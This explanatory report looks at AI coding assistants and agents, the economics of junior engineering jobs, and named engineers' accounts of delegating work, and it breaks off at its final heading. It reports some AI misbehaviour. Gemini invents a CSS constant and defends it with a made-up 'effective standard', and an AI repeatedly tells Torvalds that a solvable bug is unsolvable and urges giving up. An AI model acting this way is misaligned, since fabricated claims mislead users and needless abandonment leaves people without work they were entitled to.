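# AI coding assistants and experienced engineers: routine work, architecture and judgement, and the demand for junior engineers

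## What coding assistants do, and what makes a programming task routine

An AI coding assistant is a tool that uses artificial intelligence to help people write, change, explain or test software. Current assistants run on large language models, which are programs trained on huge amounts of text and code to predict what comes next. These assistants went on general sale in 2022, and by mid-2026 most professional developers used one every day.

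Experienced engineers often say that AI coding assistants do routine work well, such as building screens and forms, but help less with architecture and with unusual cases that call for long experience. This also matters to people in their first jobs, because companies have tended to give them the routine work. How to interpret an engineer's account depends on which tool they were using, in which year, and what counts as routine.

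### What software engineers do all week

Before anyone writes code, someone has to find out what the software should do. That usually means talking to customers, managers and other teams, whose wishes conflict, and getting them to agree on a list of requirements. The next step is design, which means deciding which parts of the system will change, where the data will be stored and what happens when something fails. *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (Raymond and Dillon, 2026) describes the checks that follow coding in a large company: colleagues review the change, automated tests show whether it works with the existing system, a scan looks for security holes, and someone approves the release. Once the software is live, engineers have to keep it running by watching for failures, tracing faults to their causes and answering complaints.

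For *Time Warp* (2025), Kumar, Goel and colleagues asked 484 Microsoft developers in June and July 2024 how many hours they had spent on each of sixteen activities in the previous working week. Meetings and other communication took the most time, about 12%. Coding new features took about 11%, debugging 9%, designing systems 6% and reviewing colleagues' code 5%. These figures are rough because the developers estimated their own hours, only 8% of those invited replied, and the company was in the middle of a security drive.

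The share also depends heavily on how coding is defined. *Knowledge Activation* (2026) cites two industry surveys that put it at 16%, and another study that put it above 60% by counting debugging and cleaning up existing code. Twenty-one developers in *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment* (2026) reported spending 29% of their week writing code. On a narrow definition, writing code is roughly between a tenth and a third of the job.

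A tool that only sped up typing would therefore leave most of the working week unchanged. Two product builders writing for the technical publisher O'Reilly in 2026 go further, arguing that product decisions, design reviews, testing, legal compliance and the release process itself held up releases, never first drafts of code. They cite Fiona Fung, a director of engineering for Anthropic's Claude Code, who said in June 2026 that writing code rarely slows her team any more, but that verification, code review and security now do.

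### Completion tools, chat and coding agents

In 1997, Microsoft's IntelliSense was already completing names in code by fixed rules. Modern completion tools use the code near the cursor to suggest the next lines, or a whole function, but only as the engineer types. The engineer decides what comes next and accepts or rejects each suggestion. GitHub Copilot made these tools popular. It appeared as a preview in June 2021 and went on sale to individuals a year later. By 2023, 56% of professional developers used it, according to a survey that Raymond and Dillon cite.

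Chat arrived with OpenAI's ChatGPT in November 2022. An engineer could ask in ordinary language for a function, an explanation or the likely cause of an error. At first the model had only what the engineer pasted into the window. Then editors such as Cursor put the chat beside the code and gave the model more of the project. Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025) note in *Echoes of AI* that engineers used chat to produce larger pieces of code than completion tools did, including full functions and boilerplate. The engineer still had to put the pieces in place, run them and report what broke.

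A coding agent takes a task described in words, reads through the project's files, plans a series of changes, makes them, runs the program and its tests, and revises the code based on the results. *Agentic Much?* (2026) dates the arrival of agents as a distinct kind of tool to the first half of 2025. *Code with Me or for Me?* (Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues, 2025) compared ten products at about that time, five agents and five completion and chat tools, and found that only the five agents could act autonomously. It likens the older tools to pair programming, where two people share a keyboard, and the agent to a fellow engineer.

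Agents spread fast. In Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026), 59% of respondents used AI agents at work in April 2026, against 31% a year before. JetBrains' *AI Coding Agents* (2026) gives a much higher figure for May to July 2026: 90% of professional developers used coding agents at least weekly, and 68% daily. A few weeks of growth can hardly explain the gap. The likelier reason is who answered, since Stack Overflow counted students, researchers and executives among its 1,100 respondents, while JetBrains, which makes programming tools, surveyed over 15,000 people in programming and closely related jobs. In the same survey, according to JetBrains' *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026), developers estimated that agents had written about 47% of their previous month's code outright. (The averages for agent-written, AI-assisted and hand-written code add up to 112%,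 so the 47% is approximate.)

Product names don't reliably identify the kind of assistant, because the products change. *Agentic Education* (2026) notes that GitHub Copilot has gained an agent mode that edits many files and runs commands, and that Cursor has changed from a chat editor into a full agent. A 2023 finding about "Copilot" therefore concerns completion and perhaps chat, while one from 2026 may concern an agent. Borg and colleagues say that their experiment, run in late 2024, largely predates agents.

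The strongest agents of late 2026 can take a written description of a whole feature, find where it belongs in a large codebase, write the code and tests, and correct many of their own mistakes. They often finish work that would take a skilled engineer a day or more. Engineers who took part in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) also used agents for work other than coding, such as drafting requirements documents, analysing logs and catching up on changes they had missed during leave. However, in the Stack Overflow survey, 63% said they rarely or never let agents run entirely on their own.

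### Two tasks, step by step

A routine task is one whose solution follows a known, documented pattern and whose result is easy to check. A non-routine task has no set pattern, and it takes judgement to decide what to do or to tell whether the result is good. Interface work covers the screens, forms and buttons people use and the standard code that connects them to existing services, and much of it is routine. Architecture means deciding how a system divides into parts and how those parts interact. It mostly isn't routine, and its decisions are hard to reverse.

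Language models have a natural advantage in routine programming tasks. Raymond and Dillon attribute this to the strict rules of programming languages, the vast amount of code paired with documentation on the public internet, and the objective signal of success provided by compilers (which translate code and reject what breaks the rules) and test suites. Public examples and automatic checks are also most of what makes a task routine.

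For example, an online shop might already let customers edit their address on its website, and its managers now want a settings page where customers choose which emails they receive. An engineer would start by copying the structure of the address page. The new page needs a form with a few checkboxes, a new column in the customer table for each choice, code to save the choices, and a rule that customers can change only their own. The manual for the shop's web framework covers all of this, as do thousands of public examples. The engineer can check the result by unticking a box and reloading the page to see if it stays unticked, and an automated test can do the same in seconds.

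Even a routine task may depend on facts that nobody has written down. Suppose a shop's marketing team sends its newsletter through an outside company that never checks the shop's database. A "no newsletter" box would then save the customer's choice correctly and pass its test, but the customer would still get the newsletter. An engineer who has worked at the shop for a year probably knows about the outside company, but a newcomer or an agent lacks this information.

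Borg and colleagues gave their participants a similar task, adding a new feature to an existing web application. This kind of task suits an experiment because it has a clear end and an outsider can start on it within an hour. For the same reasons, we learn more from experiments about routine work than about non-routine work.

Now suppose the same shop has grown. Four teams handle orders, payments, the warehouse and customer support. They all read and write to one database, and when one team changes a table, another team's code breaks. Someone proposes giving each team its own database.

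The engineers first need to know which people and programs depend on which tables. An agent can search the shop's code and list every place that uses the orders table, but that search will miss the spreadsheet the finance department uses to pull figures from the table each month. The engineers then have to work out what problem the split would solve. If the problem is broken code, an agreed procedure for changing tables might be enough. If the database is overloaded, a bigger machine might be cheaper than a split.

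Textbooks describe several ways to split a database, and a good assistant can lay out these options. After a split, the shop can no longer record an order and its payment in a single step that either wholly succeeds or wholly fails, so engineers must write code for the case where the payment goes through but the order is lost. Textbooks can't settle whether the split is worth this drawback. That depends on how often the teams block each other, whether all four will exist next year, and why somebody abandoned the same idea three years ago. The staff may know these things, but most of them aren't written down.

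Checking the decision is the hardest part, because no test returns a pass or a fail. The engineers can learn something about speed by measuring the load or splitting off one small table as a trial. They will learn little about whether the teams will work better in three years, and they can't see how the shop would have fared if they had decided the other way. Still, a project usually includes both routine and non-routine work. If the engineers go ahead, much of what follows is routine, such as writing scripts to copy tables, rewriting queries and testing that the old and new copies agree.

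Developers can later write down some of this unwritten knowledge, which economists would call tacit. According to *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (2026), what a developer knows reaches the AI only when the developer makes it explicit, for example in a specification, a test or a file of standing instructions. One line in such a file about the newsletter company would prevent that problem in every later task. The database question seems harder to settle this way.

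### Abstract, unfamiliar and hard to verify

An engineer who complains that assistants can't do "the hard parts" might mean that those parts are abstract, that they are unfamiliar, or that nobody can easily tell a good answer from a bad one. People often treat these as the same problem, but a task can easily have one without the others.

Working out a faster method for planning routes through the shop's warehouse is abstract, even mathematical. The method is also easy to verify by running it on last month's orders and comparing the distances.

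Whether a task is unfamiliar depends on the person. The settings page is unfamiliar to an engineer who has spent ten years on payment systems and never built a web page. Engineers seem, if anything, more likely to use agents for such tasks. In *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026), respondents said much of their use was for work in code, subject areas or technologies they didn't know, or for jobs they would otherwise have put off. An engineer with twenty years of experience can also be unfamiliar with a particular codebase, as in the first week of a new job. A task the engineer knows well can also involve code missing from the model's training data, such as a framework that a company built but never published.

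By contrast, an engineer may have faced the database decision four times before and still have no quick way to verify the answer. Verification takes time on smaller tasks too. In *The AI Era's Lines of Code?*, 18% of respondents mentioned the time spent checking output, which sometimes exceeded the time saved. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of developers who work with coding agents, 83% found that agents reduced their workload, while 57% rated the uncertainty about whether output was correct and complete as very or extremely demanding.

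Unfamiliarity can make verification harder, which is probably why the two get confused. The O'Reilly piece describes a backend engineer, who works on the parts of a system that users never see, building a screen with AI help. The result looks right, but its faults lie in decisions the engineer didn't know to question. According to the same piece, AI-written code also tends to be correct in isolation but inconsistent with the architecture around it, so it passes the tests for its own component and fails where components meet. Neither point is backed by measurements, but if they are right, how easy a task is to check depends partly on who is checking it.

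If assistants struggle with a task because it is abstract, stronger models should help. If they lack local knowledge, writing that knowledge down should help even if the model stays the same. Difficulty with verification is harder to overcome, because someone still has to check whether a stronger model's answer is better.

### Helping the engineer and replacing the junior

Knowing that an assistant helps the engineer who uses it doesn't tell us whether it reduces the need for junior engineers.

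Junior engineers are in their first years of work and experienced engineers have long practice, but studies draw the line between them in different places. Raymond and Dillon use seniority levels that Revelio Labs, a data company, estimates from job titles, employers, past jobs and age. They count levels 1 and 2, which cover interns, trainees and early-career workers, as junior, and everyone from level 3 up as experienced. The experienced group probably includes many people whom a twenty-year veteran would not call experienced.

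Before assistants, a senior engineer at the shop might have given the settings page described earlier to a junior, who would have spent several days on it and learned the codebase along the way. With an agent, the junior might finish in an afternoon, which makes juniors more productive for their salary and is a reason to hire them. But the senior engineer might instead describe the page directly to the agent, in which case the tool substitutes for the junior. The managers might also order ten more pages because they now cost less to build.

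Raymond and Dillon treat productivity, the reallocation of tasks, and the scale of the work as separate channels through which the tools can affect hiring, and point out that a firm's hiring figures show only the net result. Timing one engineer's work, however accurately, therefore can't show how the tools affect hiring. A fall in junior hiring can't prove that the tools do juniors' work well, either, because managers hire for the future, and some may be acting on what they expect the tools to do.

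## What economic theory predicts

Long before coding assistants went on sale, economists had theories about which workers a machine replaces and which it makes more valuable. Applied to software, most of these theories predict that experienced engineers will gain. Their predictions for junior engineers differ, mainly because they make different assumptions about what kind of knowledge a machine can acquire and how much it can do unsupervised.

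### Work that follows explicit rules

Economists usually start with the task model. Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003), in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, treated a job as a bundle of tasks and asked which of them a computer could do. They called a task routine if a machine could do it by following explicit programmed rules, as the Jacquard loom of 1801 did when it wove patterns from punched cards. They called a task non-routine if nobody understood its rules well enough to program them. Their examples included driving through city traffic and reading the handwriting on a cheque, which most adults do easily but can't explain.

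Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003) modelled total output as Q = (L_R + C)^(1−β) × L_N^β, where L_R is routine labour, C is computing, L_N is non-routine labour, and β is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the weight of non-routine work. Computing and routine labour are added together, so one can replace the other, and cheaper computers push down the pay for routine work. But their sum multiplies non-routine labour, so more computing makes each hour of problem-solving more valuable. In US data for 1960 to 1998, they found the expected shift from routine to non-routine work from the 1970s on, concentrated in the industries that computerised fastest. Much of the shift happened within occupations whose names stayed the same.

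This sounds much like what experienced engineers report about coding assistants, but "routine" has a narrower meaning here than in everyday use. Fixed rules can produce a bare form for the online shop's settings page from a database table, and web frameworks have long included generators that do so. Nobody could, however, write rules for reading a manager's request in ordinary English and working out where the page belongs in the shop's code. Much of this ordinary job was therefore non-routine by the 2003 definition, and under the task model it would have stayed with a person.

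Language models can do tasks that nobody can reduce to explicit rules, because they learn from examples. Autor and colleagues knew of software that learned patterns, but noted that it had played little part in computerisation until then. Two decades later, in *Applying AI to Rebuild Middle Class Jobs*, Autor (2024) wrote that AI had reversed the old limits, because it acquires skills that nobody can spell out but is less reliable at following rules.

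Autor argues that AI could help workers with basic training take on decisions now reserved for experts, and software is one of his examples. He presents this hopeful outcome as attainable but not certain, and says it depends on workers having some expertise of their own. He compares AI to a nail gun, which saves a roofer time but is a hazard to a home hobbyist. A junior engineer would likewise need to know enough to recognise a bad result.

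The task model may well still be right about complements. If machines do some tasks cheaply, the complementary tasks that still need people become more valuable. But the model no longer provides a way to identify those tasks.

### What people have written down

A new dividing line may be between codified knowledge, which people have written down in textbooks, manuals or public code, and tacit knowledge, which they gain by practice and seldom record. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) suggest that AI replaces codified knowledge, which is the core of formal education, and complements tacit knowledge, which senior employees hold. New graduates have mostly codified knowledge to offer employers. The paper's payroll data fit this pattern, though Brynjolfsson and his coauthors don't claim to have shown that AI caused it.

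The line between codified and tacit knowledge moves as people write more down. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) counts corrected drafts and logged decisions, along with text and code, as codified material that language models work on. Software teams produce an unusual amount of this material, including the history of every change, reviewers' comments and old bug reports.

In *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, Ide and Talamàs (2023) argue that AI can acquire tacit knowledge because it learns by example, as people do when they watch many successes and failures. The knowledge is stored in the model's parameters, which a machine can use but a person can't read. On this view, AI differs from earlier software because it can do work that nobody can codify.

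Both sides may be right about different kinds of knowledge. An experienced engineer's sense that a design will be hard to change is difficult to state as a rule, but a model can learn from the traces it has left in many public code reviews and rewrites. A company's reason for abandoning a database split three years ago may have left no trace if the people involved only talked about it, in which case a model couldn't learn it from public code. If this is right, general experience is less secure than familiarity with a particular system, and a twenty-year veteran who has just changed jobs has lost the more secure kind of knowledge.

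It is also unclear where new codified knowledge will come from. *The Capability Transfer* points out that each developer who asked a model instead of a public forum acted sensibly, but the model's knowledge came from the forum. It cites work by Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar in which a society can lose its general knowledge this way, even while individuals keep getting good advice. Programming is probably less exposed than most fields, because an agent can also learn by running code and seeing whether it works.

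### Who handles the exceptions

A junior engineer who gets stuck asks a senior. *Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production* (Garicano, 2000) explains the structure of whole organisations in the same way. Because it is hard to find out in advance who can solve a given problem, production workers learn to solve the common ones and pass the exceptions up to specialists.

How many juniors can one senior support? In 2004 Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg, in *Inequality and the Organization of Knowledge*, gave a simple formula. Suppose each junior solves a share z of problems alone and passes the rest to a senior. Each exception takes up h of the senior's time, where 1 is the time a junior spends on one problem. With n juniors, the senior is fully occupied when h × n × (1 − z) = 1, which gives

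n = 1/(h(1 − z)).

If a problem takes a junior a week and an exception takes the senior half a week, h is 0.5. When juniors solve 80% of their problems, ten of them send up two exceptions a week, and that fills the senior's time. When they solve 90%, the senior can support twenty. (Real seniors have other things to do, so ten and twenty are too high. The doubling is the point.)

Now suppose a tool solves the first 80% of problems almost free. The effect on juniors depends on who uses it and how.

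Juniors gain if they use AI assistants as advisers. A junior who could solve only 60% of problems alone now solves 80%, and the number of juniors per senior rises from five to ten. Hiring juniors becomes more attractive, provided there is enough work for them.

If the tool is an agent that takes on the problems itself, ten juniors who can solve the same 80% add nothing. The firm saves ten salaries but doesn't get any more work out of each senior, because two of every ten problems are still exceptions.

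The firm still needs juniors who can solve 90% of problems, but fewer of them. Out of twenty problems a week, the agent solves sixteen and the juniors get four. They solve two and pass two to the senior, the same number as before. If each junior handles one problem a week, the firm now needs four juniors instead of twenty. To employ all twenty again, it would need five times as much work and five times as many seniors.

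These sums hold only if everyone can see when the agent has failed. Agents sometimes return code that looks right but isn't, so somebody has to check all of their code. If checking takes the senior a tenth of a week per problem, each problem takes up 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.2 weeks of senior time. The senior can then handle only five problems a week, half as many as with ten juniors whose work needed no checking. Juniors could do some of the checking if they know enough.

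Ide and Talamàs model an economy in which firms face this choice. They distinguish AI that can only advise (a co-pilot) from AI that can also do production work (a co-worker). Co-pilots help the least knowledgeable people most, while the most knowledgeable gain most from co-workers because they can assign cheap labour to the problems it can handle. Total output is higher with co-workers.

The effects also depend on how capable the AI co-worker is. If it has about as much knowledge as a typical production worker, the best specialists switch to supervising AI, and workers on the border between production and problem-solving move up into problem-solving. The least knowledgeable workers then have weaker specialists to ask, and they lose out unless the AI is good enough. If the AI has as much knowledge as a specialist, it can advise the least knowledgeable workers cheaply, so they gain, and the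 weakest specialists move down into routine work. In software, this would mean that juniors are at risk from a modest agent and mid-level engineers from a very strong one.

The model leaves out learning and unemployment, which both matter a great deal to someone looking for a first job. People in the model never learn, so a junior stays a junior, and there is always more work than people and machines can do, so nobody is unemployed. In a version of the model where computing power exceeds what the available work requires, everyone who knows less than the AI loses their job.

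### Scale, allocation and productivity

Raymond and Dillon use a simple accounting formula, L = mT/a, for the labour a single firm needs from one group of workers. T is the total amount of software work, m is the group's share of that work, and a is how much work one person in the group completes. Each of their three channels changes one of these quantities. More projects raise T, a new division of tasks changes m, and faster work raises a.

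Productivity on single tasks is the easiest channel to overrate, because each task takes up only part of an engineer's time. Suppose coding takes 30% of that time and becomes three times faster. The same work then takes 0.7 + 0.3/3 = 0.8 of the original time, so total output rises by a factor of 1/0.8 = 1.25. Even instant coding would raise output by a factor of only 1/0.7, or about 1.43. Both figures hold if the engineer spreads the saved time over all duties in the old proportions and each change needs no more review than before.

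The answer depends heavily on the assumption that engineers spend 30% of their time coding. Raymond and Dillon used a language model to score descriptions of jobs that people started between 2018 and 2022. Coding, including testing, documenting and debugging, made up 47% of the described duties of software engineers and 7% of those of systems engineers. If those shares were also shares of time, the same threefold speed-up in coding would raise output by about 46% for the software engineer and 5% for the systems engineer. The descriptions probably overstate the time spent coding, because people rarely mention meetings in them.

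The second channel, allocation, depends on which tasks are worth delegating to an agent. Delegating a task saves time when writing the prompt, checking the result and redoing failures take less time in total than doing the task by hand. The next example, also with invented numbers, compares two tasks that would each take an engineer 60 minutes by hand.

| | Prompting | Checking | Expected rework | Total |
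|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine task | 5 min | 10 min | 0.2 × 60 = 12 min | 27 min |
| Design task | 20 min | 40 min | 0.5 × 60 = 30 min | 90 min |

The routine task would be worth delegating even if the agent failed 70% of the time. The design task isn't worth delegating, because even with no failures, the total would be 60 minutes, the same as doing it by hand. A stronger model helps with the design task only if it also needs less explanation or produces work that is quicker to check.

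The calculation also suggests why a tool might help inexperienced people most. If a beginner needs four hours to do the routine task by hand, delegating it takes 5 + 10 + 0.2 × 240 = 63 minutes. That saves the beginner almost three hours, while the experienced engineer saves 33 minutes. The beginner's real saving is probably smaller, because a beginner is likely to need more than ten minutes to check the result and to miss more faults.

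### Why helping juniors most can still cost them jobs

A senior engineer who used to give routine work, such as building a settings page, to a junior can now compare the junior with an AI agent. Like the agent, the junior takes up some of the senior engineer's time, because the work has to be explained, checked and sometimes redone. The junior also draws a salary. Any productivity the junior gains from using AI matters to this choice only if it makes the junior a better option than the agent.

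Demand for juniors can fall even if a tool raises their productivity more than experienced engineers' and nobody takes over their tasks. Suppose, for illustration, that a tool doubles what a junior completes and raises what an experienced engineer completes by a quarter, and that the firm takes on 50% more work as a result. If each group keeps its old share of the tasks, the firm needs 1.5/2 = 0.75 times as many juniors and 1.5/1.25 = 1.2 times as many experienced engineers. If experienced engineers using agents also take over a third of the juniors' tasks, the firm needs only half as many juniors as before.

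The result can go the other way. Juniors are now cheaper per task, so managers might give them a larger share of the work, as Autor hopes, or the total amount of software work might grow faster. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that higher productivity can raise or lower employment, depending partly on how strongly demand responds to it. In this example, if the shares stayed the same, that total would have to double for the firm to keep all its juniors.

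Firms also hire juniors for the experienced engineers they will become, but an employer that trains people in general skills risks losing them to a rival. According to Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem*, employers recover the cost of training by having juniors do useful work while they learn, before they can leave. If an agent does that work for almost nothing, employers can no longer recover the cost this way. But a fully trained engineer may also be worth more with agents to direct. Luis Rayo, in Kellogg Insight (2026), calls this a race between an effect that shrinks the profit from an apprentice and one that increases it.

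In *Training in the Age of AI*, Garicano and Rayo argue that the incentive to train novices depends on the expertise leverage ratio, which is the output of a fully trained person divided by that of a novice who knows just enough to outperform the AI. If a trained engineer produces five times as much as that novice, there is a lot to gain from training one. If the ratio is only 1.2, a firm has little reason to do so.

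### Observations that would separate the theories

Researchers could test some of these disagreements on the tools themselves. Running an agent with and without notes on facts the company hasn't written down would show how much the lack of local knowledge limits it. They could test judgement by giving successive models an architecture problem with every relevant fact supplied. If Ide and Talamàs are right that AI acquires tacit knowledge, newer models should make better decisions. If judgement depends on experience that leaves no usable record, they should improve much less.

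Comparing engineers can also help if it separates general experience from familiarity with a codebase. If the tools mainly lack unwritten local knowledge, engineers working in a system they know well should gain less from them than equally experienced engineers working in an unfamiliar one. If the tools mainly lack general judgement, years in the profession should matter more than familiarity.

The theory of co-pilots and co-workers implies that completion and chat tools should have favoured juniors, and that harm to them should have begun when agents spread in 2025. The Copilot hiring study does not fit this timing well, since it found that junior hiring fell while the product mainly offered completion and chat. This may be because a senior engineer with a completion tool can stop delegating, which affects juniors much as an agent would. If agents now reach the level of specialists, the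 theory predicts that the pressure will move from juniors to mid-level engineers.

Raymond and Dillon treat the effect of scale as common to junior and experienced engineers, so comparing hiring of the two groups within the same firm removes it. Records of who does which tasks could then separate the other two channels, productivity and reallocation. Productivity explains the fall in the number of juniors if those who remain still do the same share of the work, while the firm has reallocated the work if senior engineers start making the small changes that juniors used to make.

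## First-hand accounts by experienced engineers

Five well-known engineers have described in detail which work they gave to AI assistants and which they kept. Domenic Denicola has maintained jsdom, a partial web browser written in JavaScript, since 2012. Linus Torvalds created the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, and still makes the final decision on what goes into it. Andrej Karpathy is a former head of AI at Tesla. Mitchell Hashimoto develops Ghostty, a terminal program, and Salvatore Sanfilippo created the database Redis.

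Accounts like theirs are good evidence that something can happen, and often of how, because the engineer saw every request and every wrong answer. They are poor evidence of how often it happens, because these five engineers have unusual control over the code they work on, and people are more likely to write about a session that surprised them than about an ordinary one.

### Delegating what they know least

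In January 2026 Torvalds released AudioNoise, a hobby program that imitates guitar-pedal effects such as echo. According to heise's *Linus Torvalds becomes a Python Vibe Coder*, he wrote it mainly to learn the basics of digital signal processing, and about half the code is in C, the main language of the Linux kernel. Torvalds, who knows little Python, had Google's coding agent, Antigravity, write a Python tool that displays the audio samples. In project notes quoted on Simon Willison's blog (2026), Torvalds says he first searched the web and imitated what he found, then "cut out the middle-man -- me".

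Karpathy did something similar while writing nanochat, a program of about 8,000 lines that covers every step of building a small chatbot like ChatGPT. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that he wrote much of the code himself, with a completion tool. But when he rewrote the tokenizer, which cuts text into the pieces that a language model reads, he let a model write some of the Rust code because he was fairly new to that programming language. He already had a Python version that he fully understood, and tests to check the new one.

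In both cases the language was unfamiliar to the engineer but common on the public internet, and the result was easy to check. Torvalds could check his by looking at the picture. He could not judge whether the Python code was well organised, but that hardly matters in a hobby tool.

Hashimoto's first good experience was with interface work. In *My AI Adoption Journey* (2026), he recalls that, while still a sceptic, he pasted a screenshot of another program's command menu into Google's Gemini and asked for a Mac version. Gemini produced one within seconds, and Ghostty's command menu is a lightly modified copy of it. When he tried the same approach on other tasks in existing projects, the results were often poor.

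### Standard answers to unusual code

Karpathy's main complaint in October 2025 was that agents kept treating nanochat as ordinary code. He had tried Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI and found them "net unhelpful" (quoted in Willison, 2025). For example, when a model is trained on eight graphics processors at once, each processor works out its own corrections to the model, and the program has to combine them. Karpathy had written his own routine for this and didn't need the standard component in PyTorch, the library he used, but the agents kept trying to bring it back. They also added error handling for situations he had ruled out, and called outdated functions.

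Denicola ran into the same problem in March and April 2025, when he took part in a controlled trial by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. Much of the work on jsdom consists of turning published web standards into code, and he had expected this to be trivial for language models because the standards are so formal. In one case, he argued with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro about CSS, the language that sets the appearance of web pages. The standard assigns a numbered constant to older kinds of CSS rule but not to newer kinds, such as layers. Gemini gave layers a constant anyway, with an invented value of 16. When Denicola objected, the model replied that even if the specification had no such constant, a "combined, effective standard" did.

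In these failures, the models reproduced the pattern that was common in their training data. Missing information can't fully explain this. Karpathy's routine was in the code, and Denicola had told the model it was wrong, though he thinks the agents' trouble loading web standards made things worse. More notes probably wouldn't have fixed the problem, but a better model might.

Other failures came from conventions that nobody had explained to the agent. Each jsdom test links to the bug report behind it and reproduces the reported bug exactly. Neighbouring tests followed these conventions, but Cursor's agent, running mostly on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, didn't learn them from those tests. Denicola improved his prompt until the agent could write three or four tests in a row that needed no changes. Then the session would go wrong in some bizarre way, and he had to start again. He never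 wrote a permanent file of instructions, because he judged that it wouldn't be worth the effort for nine tasks.

Hashimoto wrote such a file for Ghostty. Each line records something an agent once did wrong, and he reports that the file almost completely stopped those mistakes. The problem of unwritten conventions therefore seems fixable, at least for someone who uses agents every day and notices each mistake.

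A constraint that nobody has thought of yet is harder to write down. By January 2026 Karpathy was using agents for most of his code. In *There is no skill in AI coding*, atmoio quotes his list of what still went wrong. The most common error was that the model made a wrong assumption and carried on without checking it. It also didn't ask for clarification or present trade-offs. In the earlier online shop example, an agent like this would build the "no newsletter" box without asking who sends the newsletter.

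### A bug the agent couldn't fix

*Vibing a Non-Trivial Ghostty Feature* (2025), Mitchell Hashimoto's most detailed account, describes a failure in interface work, which is supposed to be the easy part. A Ghostty update prompt had interrupted a demonstration during an OpenAI presentation, so he wanted a small notice inside the window instead. He published every session he had with the coding agent Amp while building it.

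He started without AI, by reading the manual of the framework that handles Ghostty's updates and making a rough plan. He then asked the agent to plan only the visible part, reviewed the plan and let the agent build it. The spacing and colours needed work, but seeing a first version helped him decide what he wanted.

It also had a serious bug. In windows with native Mac tabs, the notice disappeared from the title bar. After several failed attempts in the first session, Hashimoto came back to the bug later and tried four more prompts:

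1. He described the symptom and asked for the notice to stay visible.
2. He named the file and asked the agent to line up the right edge of the tab bar with the left edge of the notice.
3. He suggested attaching the tab bar to a different part of the window.
4. He pointed out which two layouts were in conflict and asked the agent to keep the tab bar to the left of the notice.

None of them worked. Hashimoto was also researching the problem himself, which is why the prompts became more specific, but he couldn't solve it either. He eventually changed the requirement so that, for the troublesome windows, the notice would appear in the bottom right corner, on top of the text. He needed this version anyway for people who hide the title bar, and the agent built it well.

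The bug was easy to check, since the notice was either visible or not, and fixing it required no major design decisions. A task can therefore be easy to check but still hard for an agent. Hashimoto's experience didn't give him the answer either, but it helped him recognize when to stop looking.

His experience mattered more in the next step. He outlined the code that would connect the notice to the update framework and asked the agent to fill it in. The result worked, but he threw it away because it mixed separate concerns and stored information in the wrong place. He traced the fault to the data structure between the screens and the update logic, which consisted of many optional fields. He replaced it by hand with one that always holds exactly one state, such as "downloading" or "ready to install". The agent then updated the rest of the code to match.

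The whole feature took sixteen sessions, $15.98 in AI charges and, by his estimate, about eight hours. He thinks he would have been slower alone, mainly because he finds adjusting the look of Mac screens tedious.

*Some thoughts on LLM coding*, a sceptical account from 2026, describes another design fault in routine code. The program had half a dozen repetitive view functions, which usually produce the individual pages in web frameworks. The engineer finally reorganised them by hand in under an hour, cutting the code to a tenth of its size, and the next half dozen views were trivial to write without AI. When an assistant produces repetitive code quickly, engineers may not notice that the code shouldn't be repetitive.

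### Four months on a Redis data type

Sanfilippo, who blogs as antirez, describes a success in *Redis array type* (May 2026). He wanted Redis to store values under numbered positions, as in a very long list with gaps. He began in January 2026 and spent the first month on the specification alone. He wrote it by hand for days, then debated it with Anthropic's Opus and later with OpenAI's GPT-5.3, asking which design was best and which parts were overengineered. The specification changed a lot as a result.

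In the second month an agent wrote the code while he kept reviewing it. He then realised that his design was wrong. Redis should not reserve a huge amount of memory to store a single value at position 293,842,948,324, but his two-level index couldn't guarantee this. He added a third level that is used only when an array needs it. He suggests that without AI he would have settled for a compromise.

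The code worked and passed a very large set of tests, but he still read all of it line by line. He found many small inefficiencies and design errors, and rewrote many of the modules, partly by hand. He spent the third month on stress tests. While trying out possible uses, he noticed that arrays suit text files, so he added a search command. He built it on an existing search library that no input can make extremely slow. The library was still somewhat slow in one common case, and he used GPT to speed it up and to fix some possible security problems.

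Sanfilippo believes he could have built the array type in four months without AI. It took him four months with AI too, but he got much more done in that time. Measuring only the project's duration would therefore have shown no gain.

Debating the design with the models helped here, but the decision to reopen it in the second month was his. An experiment he describes in *Don't fall into the anti-AI hype* (January 2026) shows the value of his written specification more clearly. He had just spent part of several weeks changing the internals of another Redis data type, working from a design document. He gave the document to Claude Code, and it reproduced his work in about twenty minutes. The document already contained most of the judgement the job needed.

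### Hard faults and large designs

In the same post, Sanfilippo describes giving Claude Code a particularly annoying kind of problem, Redis tests that failed intermittently because of timing. The agent reran the tests until the failures recurred, inspected the running processes and fixed the bugs. Such bugs are hard to find, but it is fairly easy to tell when they are gone, and an agent can handle the repetitive testing.

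Torvalds had a harder time in August 2026 with a Linux graphics driver that was treating an area of the graphics card's memory as free when the card needed it for something else. In a note that Willison quotes, he writes that an AI did much of the "grunt-work" in a "debug session from hell". It added debugging code and analysed the output for as long as he pushed it to. But several times it also told him that the problem was unsolvable and that they should just write a report, and a less experienced or less stubborn engineer might have believed it.

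Sanfilippo was still cautious about large designs in July 2026. *Control the ideas, not the code*, published that month, argues that language models write very good code at a small scale and are worse with big ideas, though improving. He therefore concludes that engineers should question the agent about the design and spend the rest of their time on testing and new ideas instead of reading the code. He still reviewed every line for Redis, out of respect for its users, but thought this mostly pointless. He expected the latest models from Anthropic and OpenAI to find more errors in his current project than he would.

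Hashimoto took the opposite view nine months earlier, when he wrote that he doesn't ship code he doesn't understand. Better models explain part of the difference, since Sanfilippo ties his change of mind to particular releases. But Sanfilippo's advice only works for people who can tell a good design from a bad one by asking about it.

A design problem can also become routine once someone has solved it. Sanfilippo's program DwarfStar runs language models on a user's own computer. To add support for the first two kinds of model, he had to steer the AI a lot and read up on how each kind works. He reports in *Not just development, distribution of software may change as well* that GPT-5.6 added a third in about two hours in July 2026, without such help. He credits both GPT-5.6's greater ability and the examples it found in his existing code.

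### How quickly they changed their minds

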